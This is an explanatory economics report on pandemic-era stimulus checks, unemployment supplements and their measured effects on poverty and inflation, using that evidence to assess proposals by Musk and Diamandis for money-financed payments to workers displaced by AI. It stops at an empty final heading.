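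The child tax credit lifted 2.9 million children out of poverty in 2021, according to *The Impact of the 2021 Expanded Child Tax Credit on Child Poverty* (Burns and Fox, 2022). The stimulus payments kept 8.9 million people of all ages out of poverty, according to a Census figure in KSL's *Child poverty rate fell by nearly half in 2021*. The two numbers can't be added, since many families needed both payments to rise above the poverty line. The number of poor children rose by over 5 million in 2022, after the payments and the larger credit had expired, according to *Poverty Measure That Includes Government Assistance Increased to 12.4% in 2022* (Burns, 2023).

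Statisticians make such estimates by subtracting a payment from each family's yearly resources and counting how many families would then fall below the poverty line. Suppose the line for a couple with two children is $30,000 and the family has $26,000 from other sources. The 2021 stimulus payment of $5,600 raises their resources to $31,600, which puts them above the line. If they had $20,000 from other sources, the same payment would help them at least as much, but they would still be below the line and the poverty rate would not change.

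The calculation also assumes that people would have worked and earned the same without the payment. This is reasonable for a single check, but less so when payments continue for years.

### Trials that found little benefit from one payment

A falling poverty rate doesn't show whether people feel much better, so researchers also ran randomized trials. Brian Jacob, Natasha Pilkauskas and colleagues studied a single $1,000 payment to low-income Americans during the pandemic. They found no average effect on material hardship, such as trouble paying for food or rent, or on mental health.

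Beginning in July 2020, Ania Jaroszewicz and colleagues randomly assigned more than 5,000 people with low incomes to receive $500, $2,000 or nothing, and surveyed them over the next 15 weeks. Bank data showed that recipients spent more for a few weeks. But they reported no better finances, health or state of mind than people who received nothing, and their answers to some questions were slightly worse. Experts asked beforehand had predicted clear improvements. Jaroszewicz and colleagues suggest that a modest sum may have made people more aware of the needs they still could not meet.

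These results seem to contradict the poverty figures, but several things allow both to be true:

- The poverty rate covers a whole year of income, while the surveys asked how people were doing in the weeks and months after the payment. A household that falls $1,000 short every month can cover the gap with $2,000 for two months. It has $2,000 more for the year, but by the third month it is short again.
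- The trials measured the effect of extra money on top of government aid. People in the comparison group could also receive stimulus payments and unemployment benefits, so no trial compared pandemic cash with no cash.
- The public payments were often larger. A couple with two young children received $5,600 from the 2021 stimulus alone, plus at least $500 a month from the child tax credit in the second half of the year.
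- A family can be less poor without giving a different answer on a questionnaire about stress.

According to survey-based assessments by the Census Bureau and Federal Reserve, cited by GAO, the stimulus and child payments reduced financial hardship and the number of families without enough to eat. These assessments cover the real programs, but changes in the economy could explain part of the improvement. The trials rule that out by comparing people at the same time, so they are better evidence about the effect of a single extra payment, though not about pandemic aid as a whole.

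The trials give reason for caution about using irregular checks in the transition that Diamandis describes. A payment of $1,000 or $2,000 can cover an overdue bill, but there is little evidence that it leaves a poor household better off a few months later.

### Unemployment supplements and the return to work

Congress also raised unemployment benefits, first by $600 a week and later by $300. With the $600 increase, a worker who had earned $600 a week and would normally have received $300 in benefits got $900, more than her old wage. If generous payments make people stop looking for work, the effect should have been easy to see.

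Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2024), in *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits*, used administrative records to show that the pandemic unemployment supplements had a large effect on spending and a slight effect on the rate at which people found jobs. An earlier version, *Spending and Job Search Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (2021), estimated that the supplements raised overall spending by 2.0 to 2.6 percent and lowered employment by 0.2 to 0.4 percent, which would be 300,000 to 600,000 people in a workforce of 150 million.

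Unemployed people kept spending heavily even after months of extra benefits had left them with more money than usual. Ganong and colleagues infer that some people spend most of what they receive because of lasting habits as well as low bank balances. This is slightly at odds with the idea that the 2021 stimulus produced little spending because households already had plenty of cash. Both explanations may be right, but for different people, since most stimulus recipients had never lost their jobs.

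The Congressional Research Service's *How Did COVID-19 Unemployment Insurance Benefits Impact Consumer Spending and Employment?* cites research finding that ending a person's benefits altogether made them more likely to return to work, but ending only the $300 supplement did not. It also cites a finding that unemployed people without benefits were more likely to report trouble with food, housing and household bills. Losing all support may therefore push some people into work sooner, but cause considerable hardship for those who don't find a job.

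The unemployment supplements helped people who had lost wages more than the stimulus checks did. They went specifically to those people and arrived every week, and three $600 payments added up to more than the $1,400 check. Their weakness was that they depended on the unemployment system and its rules about who counts as unemployed.

### Continuing payments in Kenya

All the American payments were short-term. The best evidence on a longer commitment during the pandemic comes from rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly had been paying whole villages since before COVID-19 arrived. Researchers had randomly assigned villages to four groups. Adults in the first group were to receive about 75 cents a day for 12 years. The second group got the same daily amount for two years, the third got a single lump sum, and a comparison group got nothing.

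Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues interviewed people there by telephone in the first months of the pandemic. People in villages that had received money reported less hunger, illness and depression than those in the comparison villages. These improvements were modest, but the American trials of one-off cash produced no real improvement. Recipients also made fewer hospital visits.

The money did not protect recipients' earnings. Before the pandemic, some had used it to start small businesses, and much of the extra income from those businesses disappeared when the economy closed. Banerjee and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people had taken more risk because the payments limited how badly things could go. Altucher's forecast that displaced workers will start many new companies depends on people taking similar risks, and the Kenyan result mildly supports it. But most of those businesses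 were tiny, and 75 cents a day did much more to reduce hunger in a Kenyan village than it would to cover rent in America.

The villages differed in how much they had received as well as for how long, so the comparison with the United States can't isolate the effect of continuity. The village payments are still the closest thing in the pandemic record to a basic income already running when the shock came, so people did not have to wait for a legislature to pass a law or for a tax office to find them.

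### When the job doesn't come back

Most pandemic income losses were temporary. Restaurants, shops and offices closed and reopened, and by the summer of 2022 US employment was back at its pre-pandemic level. Many people returned to their old employer, and Ganong and colleagues found that these recalls were an important part of job-finding throughout the pandemic.

The small effect of pandemic benefits on employment is hard to generalize to workers replaced by AI, because they can't expect their employers to call them back. Generous payments can't reduce employment much if there are no jobs to find. But if the available jobs pay much less, some people may turn them down for as long as the payments last, and the pandemic offers little evidence on how many would.

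A more basic difference is the size of the loss. The call center supervisor mentioned earlier made $60,000 a year, or about $164 per calendar day. The table shows how much of that pretax salary several payments would replace.

| Payment | Amount | Share of a year's salary | Days of old pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One $1,400 check | $1,400 | 2 percent | 9 |
| All three rounds, single adult | $3,200 | 5 percent | 19 |
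| All three rounds, couple with two young children | $11,400 | 19 percent | 69 |
| Unemployment insurance at half pay for 26 weeks | $15,000 | 25 percent | 91 |
| Diamandis's $3,000 a month for a year | $36,000 | 60 percent | 219 |

All three stimulus payments together would replace less than three weeks of a single person's salary. To replace the full salary, the government would have to send the check that Musk cites as a precedent 43 times a year. Diamandis's monthly payment is much larger than any payment the government sent to all households in the pandemic, and only the weekly unemployment supplements came close to it.

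Suppose the supervisor is single and spends $4,000 a month. Unemployment insurance pays her $2,500 a month for six months, which leaves her $1,500 short each month. A $1,400 check covers slightly less than one month of that shortfall. In the pandemic, her call center might have reopened by the time her benefits ran out. If AI has replaced the call center, she is short the full $4,000 a month from the seventh month on, and the same check lasts about ten days.

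## How much the pandemic payments added to inflation

American households spent only about a quarter of their first stimulus payment within three months, so they still had much of the money when shops and restaurants reopened in 2021. Inflation then rose from around 2 percent a year to 7.9 percent in the 12 months to February 2022 (Fortune, 2023). Most estimates of government support's contribution fall between 2 and 3 percentage points. These estimates cover far more than the checks, which made up about a sixth of federal pandemic spending.

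### How a payment can raise prices

Suppose the buyers in a town have $2 million to spend on cars and the dealers have 100 cars, so the average price is $20,000. The government sends the buyers another $200,000, and they spend all of it on cars. The new average price depends on how many more cars the dealers can get.

| Extra cars | Cars sold | Average price | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | $20,000 | none |
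| 5 | 105 | $20,952 | 4.8 percent |
| None | 100 | $22,000 | 10 percent |

Economists call supply inelastic when output hardly responds to a higher price, as in the bottom row. The supply of many goods was inelastic in 2021. People who could not travel or eat out bought cars and furniture instead, and factories and shipping lines could not keep up. The prices of those goods rose, and other prices did not fall enough to offset this, so the average price level rose.

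### Comparing the United States with other countries

One way to estimate the effect is to compare the United States with countries that gave their people less. *Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?* (Jordà, Liu, Nechio and Rivera-Reyes, 2022), a San Francisco Fed study, compared it with nine other rich countries using core inflation, which leaves out food and energy. During 2021, core inflation rose from below 2 percent to above 4 percent in the United States, and from around 1 percent to 2.5 percent on average in the other countries. Disposable income, the money people have after taxes and government transfers, had also risen much more in the United States.

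The four economists divided countries into those with generous support and those with modest support, and estimated how inflation responded when disposable income rose above its earlier trend. They estimated that US inflation would have been about 3 percentage points lower by the end of 2021 if American support had been as modest as in the less generous countries. This figure covers everything that raised household incomes, including unemployment benefits. It is very uncertain because they had only a short run of data from the pandemic. They add that without the support, the economy might have fallen into deflation and grown more slowly.

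De Soyres, Santacreu and Young (2022), in *Demand-Supply imbalance during the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied the goods market. They measured stimulus as government spending above its pre-pandemic trend. As lockdowns eased and people moved around more, purchases of goods grew faster in countries with more stimulus, but industrial production did not grow faster. This matches the bottom row of the car example, where demand rises but output does not.

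De Soyres and colleagues then compared stimulus with inflation across 52 countries, subtracting each country's average inflation in 2015–2019 from its rate in the 12 months to February 2022. That end date mostly excludes the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. They associate US stimulus with 2.6 percentage points of the American increase. But their stimulus measure counts all extra government spending, and the result is a correlation. Countries that suffered most in the pandemic may have spent more and also had more inflation for other reasons. The result held up when they controlled for lost production and reduced movement, but they still call the estimate illustrative and perhaps at the higher end.

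They also associate American stimulus, through trade, with 2.3 percentage points of inflation in Canada and 0.6 in the United Kingdom. Canadians faced higher prices without receiving the checks, and the same could happen in any country that trades heavily with one issuing money on the scale Musk proposes.

The Economic Policy Institute's *No association between more fiscal relief and core inflation acceleration* disputes that countries that spent more on relief had more inflation. It compares changes in core inflation up to October 2021, four months before de Soyres and colleagues' cutoff, across a group that includes Turkey and Costa Rica as well as the rich countries of western Europe. Core inflation rose by 1.9 percentage points in Turkey, where relief was only 2.7 percent of GDP, and by 2.4 points in the US, where relief was 25 percent. A few countries like Turkey can hide a real link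 in a simple comparison. But the San Francisco result also depends on a handful of countries, and on the assumption that they would otherwise have had similar inflation.

### Shortages, energy and jobs

Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimated how much energy prices, food prices, shortages, and the number of job vacancies per unemployed person each contributed to inflation. In *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023), they used four linked equations, for wages, prices, and people's short-run and long-run expectations of inflation. They measured shortages by how often people searched Google for the word "shortage".

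Shortages were the main cause of inflation in the spring of 2021. Energy prices explain much of the further rise in late 2021 and the first half of 2022. Competition for workers contributed little at first, but its effects last longer. In one model, the effect of a single price shock mostly disappears within a quarter, but a permanently tighter labor market of the kind seen in the pandemic adds about 0.7 percentage points to inflation after six quarters and 1 point after twelve.

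Bernanke and Blanchard write that "excessive aggregate demand set off the inflation", mainly by pushing up commodity prices and the prices of goods that producers could not supply quickly. They do not conclude that the stimulus did little harm, and they give no separate figure for government support because their method cannot provide one. In the car example with no extra cars, they would count the $2,000 increase as the effect of a shortage, even though the town has as many cars as before and only the amount of money has changed.

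In *What Caused U.S. Postpandemic Inflation?*, Lorenzoni extends Bernanke and Blanchard's model by letting the state of supply chains depend on demand. In the extended model, supply chains on their own explain little, and fiscal policy accounts for a cumulative 2.4 percentage points of inflation from early 2020 to early 2025. Bernanke and Blanchard still conclude in the published version of their paper, *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2025), that most of the surge came from price shocks rather than wages. The two results are compatible because Lorenzoni examines what caused some of those shocks.

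### What investors expected after the Georgia elections

The best attempt to separate cause from coincidence uses a few days in January 2021. Georgia was holding runoff elections for two Senate seats, and the Democrats needed both for a majority. With a majority they could pass a large stimulus, and without one they probably could not. Hazell and Hobler (2024), in *Do Deficits Cause Inflation?*, used the result as a test, in four steps:

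1. **The surprise.** Investment banks gave the Democrats about a 50 percent chance. They expected $900 billion of stimulus if the Democrats won and none if they lost. The victory therefore raised expected stimulus by $450 billion, or 2.1 percent of GDP.
2. **The reaction.** Inflation swaps are contracts whose payout depends on future consumer prices. Between January 5 and 7, the price level that investors expected in two years' time rose by 0.39 percent.
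3. **The ratio.** Dividing 0.39 by 2.1 gives a price rise of 0.19 percent for each 1 percent of GDP.
4. **The total.** The relief laws of December 2020 and March 2021 together cost 13 percent of GDP, and 13 × 0.19 is about 2.5 percent.

Prices rose about 7.5 percent more than normal over 2021 and 2022, and Hazell and Hobler attribute around a third of that excess to the two laws. Other economists had struggled to separate the effect of the stimulus from those of oil prices and shipping delays, but these other factors would affect this estimate only if important news about them arrived in the same three days.

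The Capitol riot on January 6 may also have affected the prices used in the main estimate. Counting only price changes before the riot halves that estimate, while a second method, which follows daily betting odds on the elections over about two months, nearly doubles it. Applied to both laws, these results give a range of roughly 1 to 5 percent. Hazell and Hobler regard their main figure as a likely minimum because inflation forecasts tend to react too little to news. They also warn that the last step of the calculation assumes each dollar of the full stimulus had the same effect as each dollar of the surprise.

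Short-term interest rates did not rise after the election. Investors apparently expected that the Federal Reserve would not raise rates to offset the extra spending, and Hazell and Hobler think this is one reason the deficits caused inflation.

### Why the estimates differ

Economists at the San Francisco Fed had published a much lower estimate in 2021. They expected the American Rescue Plan, the March 2021 law that included the $1,400 payments, to add 0.3 percentage points to inflation in 2021 and slightly more than 0.2 in 2022, according to Fox Business' *Biden's stimulus plan fueling inflation surge, San Francisco Fed analysis shows*.

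| Source | Support covered | What the figure measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Fed forecast, in Fox Business | American Rescue Plan | Yearly inflation | 0.3 points in 2021, just over 0.2 in 2022 |
| Liu and Rivera-Reyes | Income support beyond that of less generous countries | Core inflation at the end of 2021 | about 3 points |
| de Soyres and colleagues | All government spending above trend | Inflation in the 12 months to February 2022 | 2.6 points |
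| Hazell and Hobler | The laws of December 2020 and March 2021 | Total price rise over 2021 and 2022 | 2.5 percent |
| Lorenzoni | Fiscal policy | Inflation added up from early 2020 to early 2025 | 2.4 points |

The last four estimates differ more than they appear to. If support adds 2.5 points to the yearly inflation rate for two years, prices end up about 5 percent higher, twice Hazell and Hobler's main figure of 2.5 percent over the whole two years. Their figure leaves out the first relief law of March 2020, which they estimate would add another 1.9 percent if the same ratio applied.

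The low forecast deserves the least weight because it relied on how US inflation had responded to a tight labor market in the past. Bernanke and Blanchard found that wages behaved much as past experience suggested, but that most of the early inflation came from the market for goods, which forecasters weren't focusing on. A method that measures demand through the labor market would miss much of that inflation.

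Estimates also depend on the period studied. Hale, Leer and Nechio (2025), in *Fiscal policy design and inflation*, followed ten large economies week by week from February 2020 to September 2021. They found that announcing support worth 10 percent of GDP raised inflation by only 0.4 percentage points after three months. They attribute other economists' larger estimates to the inclusion of later data, from when most economies had reopened and the effects had built up.

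### The checks alone

None of the figures in the table can be attributed to the stimulus checks alone. The government spent nearly $5 trillion on pandemic relief, according to Chicago Booth Review's *How Much Did COVID Stimulus Checks Spur Inflation?* (2026), and the three rounds of checks cost $837.5 billion. The checks made up about a fifth of the cost of the two laws that Hazell and Hobler studied. The rest included unemployment benefits, aid to states, and money for businesses, tests and vaccines.

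If every dollar of relief had raised prices equally, the checks would have added a fifth of 2.5 percent, or 0.5 percent. Many well-off households saved their checks, while unemployed people spent most of their benefits, which suggests a lower figure. On the other hand, Hale and colleagues found that support had a faster and larger effect when it included cash payments. When consumers were also growing more confident, a package worth 10 percent of GDP raised inflation by nearly 0.7 points within two weeks.

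The closest study of the checks themselves looks at car purchases. In *Stimulating Auto Markets* (Becker Friedman Institute, 2026), David Berger, Geoffrey Gee, Nick Turner and Eric Zwick compare neighborhoods that received different amounts of money because their families differed in size and structure. They estimate that stimulus led people to buy 5.5 million extra vehicles from 2020 to 2022, an increase of 3.2 percent. They also find that over three years, households spent about 19 cents of each stimulus dollar on cars and 47 cents on purchases of all kinds. Households had spent much less in the first three months, so the money they initially saved did eventually add to demand.

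Chicago Booth Review presents the study as a challenge to the view that stimulus mainly fueled inflation. The 4.2 percent rise in new vehicle sales supports that challenge, because buyers who got additional cars did not just pay higher prices. But comparing neighborhoods can't show by itself that the whole country bought more cars. If the number of cars were fixed, families with large checks could outbid families elsewhere, and the comparison would still find extra sales. The four economists need a model of the car market to estimate the effect on national prices from local sales, so their conclusion about inflation depends more on assumptions than their conclusion about spending does.

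### What one household gained

This example uses a single adult who spends $40,000 a year and received $1,400 in March 2021. It assumes that everything she buys rises in price by the same percentage, that the higher prices apply for the whole of each year, and that her other income does not change. The low case uses the San Francisco Fed's forecast for the American Rescue Plan. The high case assumes that all prices are 3 percent higher in both years, based on Liu and Rivera-Reyes's estimate for core inflation.

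| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Extra cost of her purchases, first year | $120 | $1,200 |
| Gain after one year | $1,280 | $200 |
| Extra cost of her purchases, second year | $200 | $1,200 |
| Gain or loss after two years | $1,080 gain | $1,000 loss |

The high case is unfavorable to the check because it counts her losses from inflation caused by all government support but only one payment as a gain. She probably also received $600 a few months earlier, and the support may have helped her keep her job. Her pay may also have risen. Jorda and Nechio, in *Inflation and Wage Growth Since the Pandemic*, estimate that direct transfers 5 percentage points above trend raised both inflation and wage growth by about 3 points at their peak. Someone living on savings or a fixed pension would not have that wage growth to offset higher prices.

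Because everyone below the income limit got the same amount, people who spent little benefited most. With prices 3 percent higher, anyone who spent less than about $46,700 gained more from the payment than they lost to inflation in the first year. A person spending $20,000 had a net gain of $800. Inflation of this kind works like a tax on everyone's spending, including that of people who received no check.

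### Scarce goods in 2021 and plentiful goods later

The main difference between 2021 and the economy Musk predicts is supply. In 2021, factories were short of parts, many people had not returned to work, and extra stimulus did not bring extra production. In the economy Musk predicts, robots would increase production. If they doubled the number of cars in the example to 200, buyers with $2.2 million would pay an average of $11,000, and the government could send them far more money without raising the average price above $20,000. The pandemic therefore doesn't show that large payments must cause inflation when output is growing fast.

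The pandemic does show how prices can rise when payments arrive before supply grows. Musk and Diamandis would start sending checks when office workers lose their jobs, possibly years before robots add to the supply of housing and food. In 2021, spare capacity in restaurants and hotels did not keep car prices down, and cheap software would not keep rents down either.

Inflation also depends on who receives the money. The pandemic programs paid people who still had their jobs as well as people who had lost them, and Americans' disposable income rose well above its normal level. Payments that only replaced lost wages would be less inflationary, even if output had not yet grown, but Musk wants to pay everyone.

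His plan would also give people little reason to limit their spending, because no tax would follow the newly created money. This holds under two views of how deficits cause inflation. Some economists argue that deficits do so only when people don't expect future taxes to cover the debt. Barro and Bianchi (2023) take this approach in *Fiscal Influences on Inflation in OECD Countries, 2020-2022* and regard deficits as a primary cause of the pandemic inflation. In *Deficits and Inflation*, Angeletos, Lian and Wolf (2026) show that a model in which households spend more when they have more money predicts much the same link between deficits and inflation.

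The central bank can also limit inflation. Sumner argues in *Fiscal shocks, inflation and the Lucas Critique* that after the experience of 2021 and 2022, the Federal Reserve would be far more likely to offset a large deficit with tighter money. It could hardly do that while creating the money for the checks.

A single round of payments in ordinary conditions would probably add little to inflation. The Yale Budget Lab estimated that $2,000 checks costing $450 billion, slightly more than the 2021 round, would raise inflation by less than 0.1 percentage points in the following years, according to Axios' *Trump's $2,000 tariff checks would cost $450 billion, analysis finds* (2025). Applying Hazell and Hobler's ratio to the same sum, in an economy of around $29 trillion, gives a price rise of about 0.3 percent over two years.

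The same ratio gives a rough estimate of how much Diamandis's $3,000 a month would raise prices if output did not grow. Paying 10 million displaced workers for a year would raise prices by about 0.2 percent over two years. Paying 194 million people, at a cost of nearly a quarter of GDP, would raise them by almost 5 percent. The second estimate applies the ratio to payments much larger than the stimulus it came from, and Hazell and Hobler note that larger shocks may have proportionally larger effects. It also covers only one year of payments, while Diamandis expects the difficult period to last two to five years.

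## Whether machine output could outrun issued money, and whether money would stop mattering

Musk forecasts that machines will add goods faster than the government adds money. This is mostly a matter of arithmetic and can be roughly checked against US data. If output grew steadily by 26 percent a year, the government could send every adult about $1,900 a month without causing inflation. If the growth came late, it could pay almost nothing without inflation in the years when displaced office workers most needed the money. Musk's further claim that money will eventually stop mattering is plausible for many everyday goods, but not for land, energy or anything else that robots can't multiply freely.

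### The equation behind the forecast

Musk divides the money supply by output to get the price level. This is a simplified form of what economists call the equation of exchange:

money supply × velocity = price level × output

The velocity of money is how many times a year people spend the average dollar on final goods and services. Each side of the equation is the country's total spending in a year. Dividing both sides by output gives the price level:

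price level = money supply × velocity ÷ output

Musk leaves out velocity, which does no harm as long as it stays the same. For small changes, the equation becomes a sum of growth rates:

inflation ≈ growth of money + growth of velocity − growth of output

If the money supply grows 6 percent, output grows 2 percent and velocity doesn't change, prices rise about 4 percent. That is close to what happened in 2026. M2, the usual broad measure of money, covers cash, most bank deposits and retail money market funds. It reached $23.5 trillion in October, up 5.9 percent in a year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Money Stock Measures*. Consumer prices rose 4 percent over the same period, Rugaber reported in *As higher prices seep into broader economy, Fed officials consider faster hikes* (2026).

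The equation is true by definition, because economists calculate velocity by dividing GDP by the money supply, so it can't predict anything on its own. The St. Louis Fed's *Velocity of M2 Money Stock (M2V)* (2026) puts velocity at 1.411 for the first quarter of 2026. M2 averaged $22.5 trillion in that quarter, so GDP was running at about $31.8 trillion a year. Musk's forecast is a claim about how the equation's terms will change.

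In late 2025 Musk guessed that output would start growing faster than money within three years, and that prices would then fall and interest rates would go to zero (Pringle, 2025, *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’*). If output is now growing about 2 percent a year, its growth rate would have to triple to match the present growth of money, even before the government made any cash payments.

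### How large a check growth would allow

Paying $1,000 a month to 265 million adults costs $3.2 trillion a year, or 13.5 percent of M2. If the government creates all of this money, velocity stays the same and banks add no money of their own, output must grow 13.5 percent in the first year to keep prices level. China's economy grew about that fast in 2007, but the US economy has not done so in any year since the Second World War.

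Banks also create money when they lend, and M2 grew 5.9 percent last year with no checks issued. If that growth continued alongside the checks, output would have to grow about 19 percent to keep prices stable. If output grew only 2 percent, prices would rise by about 17 percent.

The table shows the largest monthly check each adult could receive without prices rising, if the government created all the new money. Both columns start from October's M2 and assume constant velocity. In the steady case, output grows tenfold in ten years. In the late case, it grows 5 percent a year for seven years and then doubles every year for three, the path used earlier to reconcile Musk's forecast with Diamandis's.

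| Year | Steady growth of 26 percent | Late growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,900 | $370 |
| 4 | $3,800 | $430 |
| 7 | $7,600 | $500 |
| 8 | $9,600 | $10,400 |
| 10 | $15,200 | $41,600 |

With steady growth, the first year's check nearly matches the $25,000 a year that Yang suggests, and later checks provide a high income. With late growth, the checks in the first seven years are too small to live on. If bank lending kept adding 5.9 percent a year to the money supply, no check would be possible until year eight.

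Paying every adult Diamandis's $3,000 a month would require output to grow about 40 percent in the first year. Paying it only to 10 million displaced workers would require 1.5 percent growth. Issued money could therefore support a fairly generous payment early in the transition, but only if few people received it.

The equation also limits how much of the country's lost wages new money can replace:

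largest total payment, as a share of GDP at the start of the year = growth of output ÷ velocity

If output grows 26 percent in a year, new money can equal at most 18 percent of GDP without raising prices, assuming steady velocity. If wages made up 60 percent of GDP and disappeared, output would have to grow about 85 percent in a single year for new money to replace them under the same conditions.

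When output grows, a government can hold the money supply steady and let prices fall, as Musk imagined in January, or issue money until prices stop falling, as he proposed in April. It can do some of each, but households can't get the full benefit of both from the same growth.

### When people spend faster or slower

Velocity has varied over long periods. It peaked at about 2.2 in 1997, according to *M2 Velocity*, a guide for traders, and has mostly been between 1.2 and 1.5 since the 2008 financial crisis. A return to 2.2 would raise prices by 56 percent if money and output stayed the same.

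Milton Friedman's helicopter story explains why newly issued money tends to raise prices. In 1969, the economist imagined a helicopter dropping $1,000 in bills over a community whose members together earn $10,000 a year and already hold $1,000 in cash, or 5.2 weeks' income. Prices would not change if they kept the new bills and held 10.4 weeks' income in cash, but "this is not the way people behave", Friedman writes in a passage reproduced in *Helicopter Drop or Helicopter Printing Press (“Helicopter Ben” Bernanke)*. They have no new reason to hold the extra cash, so they try to spend it. Since one person's spending is another's income, the community can't get rid of the money, and prices rise until its cash, now $2,000, is again worth 5.2 weeks' income.

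Friedman first assumed that everyone was sure the drop would never happen again. He then considered continuing drops of money that people came to expect, which are much closer to a monthly check. In that case people hold less cash because inflation keeps reducing its value, and prices rise by more than the money supply alone would explain.

Pandemic households spent their money more slowly than Friedman's villagers. M2 rose by about 40 percent in the two years after February 2020, but consumer prices rose by only about 10 percent because people saved much of what they received. Velocity fell sharply and later recovered, so inflation continued after the money supply had stopped growing. A government that looked only at prices in the first year of a program could easily conclude that the program was harmless.

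Job losses from AI could also lower velocity. If displaced workers cut back and total spending fell 10 percent, velocity would drop from 1.41 to about 1.27. The government could then restore spending to its old level by increasing the money supply 11 percent, enough to pay each adult about $820 a month. This is the most convincing reason to issue money before output has grown. But if people later became less afraid and spent their savings, the government would have to take some of the money back through taxes or bond sales.

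Musk's own forecast could push velocity the other way. Anyone who believes money won't matter in 2036 has a reason to spend it before then or exchange it for land. If enough people did so, prices would rise before any abundance arrived.

### Falling prices with and without falling demand

Musk and some of his supporters say checks are needed to prevent deflation. Musk wrote on X that if AI and robots massively increase output, "you actually MUST issue dollars to people or there will be massive disinflation", according to Ellen Brown, who writes about money and banking. Brown agrees, and compares the danger to the Great Depression, when food rotted in the fields while unemployed people starved.

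The comparison fits only one kind of deflation. In *Deflation*, a speech he gave as a Federal Reserve governor, Bernanke (2002) attributed almost every deflation to a collapse in total spending so severe that producers have to keep cutting prices. Productivity-led deflation instead happens because goods cost less to make.

For example, a bakery that sells a loaf for $4 and spends $3.60 to make it earns 40 cents. If new machines halve the cost to $1.80 and competition halves the price to $2, the bakery earns 20 cents a loaf. That is the same 10 percent margin, and each cent buys more if other prices have fallen too. If the price instead falls to $2 because customers have lost their incomes, while the cost stays at $3.60, the bakery loses $1.60 on every loaf and soon lays off its staff.

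The economist George Selgin argues in *Less Than Zero* (1997) that central banks should allow the first kind of deflation. Under what he calls a productivity norm, prices fall as fast as productivity rises, while money wages stay roughly level and buy more each year. Selgin thinks this distorts the economy less than creating enough money to hold prices up. In the essay that contains his helicopter story, Friedman similarly argued that mild, steady deflation would be ideal, because people could hold cash without giving up interest. The combination of zero interest rates and falling prices that Musk predicts is therefore not necessarily a sign of trouble.

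Selgin's argument works best for people who still have a wage. In Musk's scenario, machines lower the bakery's costs by replacing bakers, so customers can benefit from good deflation while the former bakers spend less. Debt makes this worse, because Yang's middle manager owes the same number of dollars on the mortgage whatever happens to prices. If prices and the manager's income both halve, the monthly payment takes twice as large a share of that income.

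Something like this happened in the late nineteenth century. Prices in the United States fell for years while output grew, and indebted farmers campaigned for a larger money supply. A payment to people who have lost wages would help them with their debts, but this is an argument about who gets the income. It doesn't show that the government must stop prices from falling or create money to fund the payment.

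### What the Federal Reserve sees in 2026

So far AI appears to be raising prices. Several Federal Reserve officials said in November that data center construction had sharply increased demand for computer chips, electricity and copper (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). Smartphone prices had just risen at the fastest pace on record. Tariffs and the Iran war have also pushed up prices. Lorie Logan, who heads the Dallas Fed, pointed to child care and restaurant meals, whose prices have little to do with AI, tariffs or the war.

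In a May speech, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, St. Louis Fed head Alberto Musalem (2026) explained why a technology that will eventually lower costs can raise prices first. He compared AI to good news about the future. Companies invest and shareholders spend because they expect to be richer, so demand increases before the technology has added much supply. Even growth that has already begun can raise inflation if people expect it to last, because they spend more in anticipation of higher incomes.

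Musalem describes himself as an optimist about AI, but economists at his bank estimated only a 25 percent chance that the country was in a period of high productivity growth in early 2026. Gains may come slowly because companies have to retrain people and reorganize work before a new technology makes them more productive. He would keep interest rates high enough to restrain demand now and lower them if the gains arrive. He warns that the Federal Reserve helped cause the inflation of the 1970s by overestimating how fast the economy could grow.

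Federal Reserve Chair Kevin Warsh is more hopeful that AI will let the economy grow without worsening inflation, but he expects a "very bumpy" path, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026).

Musk expects interest rates to fall to zero, whereas Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, thinks faster productivity growth could raise them even if inflation declines, because companies would want to borrow more to invest. Michael Barr, another Federal Reserve governor, expects the AI boom to be an "unlikely" reason "for lowering policy rates" (Bloomberg's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026)). These views are partly compatible, because borrowing could be expensive in real terms even at zero interest. If prices fall 20 percent a year, a zero-interest loan costs the borrower 25 percent in real terms, since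 each dollar repaid after a year buys 25 percent more than it did when borrowed.

The Federal Reserve aims for inflation of 2 percent, so it would act to keep prices from collapsing. If output grew 26 percent a year and velocity stayed the same, it would want the money supply to grow about 28 percent. This would raise the first year's largest possible check from $1,900 to about $2,100 a month. But the Federal Reserve normally adds money by buying bonds and making loans cheaper, so it could meet its inflation target without sending households anything.

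### The standard case for money-financed transfers

Mainstream economists have long taken money-financed transfers seriously, mostly as a remedy for weak demand. Friedman proposed in 1948 that the government create money to cover all its deficits and destroy money when it ran a surplus. In a 2002 speech, Bernanke described a tax cut paid for with new money as a way to fight deflation.

Bernanke returned to helicopter money in Brookings' *What tools does the Fed have left?* in 2016. In the plan he described, quoted in niepelt.ch's *Helicopter Drops of Money*, the central bank adds money to the Treasury's account, and the Treasury spends it or returns it to taxpayers. The increase in the money supply is permanent, so people have no reason to save for a future tax bill. Bernanke expected this to work even when interest rates were already zero and government debt was high. But he called the chance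 of the United States using it in the foreseeable future "extremely low", as quoted in The Money Illusion's *Bernanke on helicopter money*.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research institute, notes in a critique that supporters of the idea want it for times when interest rates are near zero and ordinary tools have stopped working. But in October 2026 the Federal Reserve's main rate was about 3.9 percent and inflation was twice the Fed's target. New money for households would have forced the Fed to raise rates further.

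Musk's policy could become conventional later. If AI pushed inflation below 2 percent while interest rates were at zero, Bernanke's argument would apply, and checks to households would be a reasonable way to add money. This suggests funding aid from taxes or borrowing in the early years and issuing money only once prices are falling.

### Why a check would still be debt

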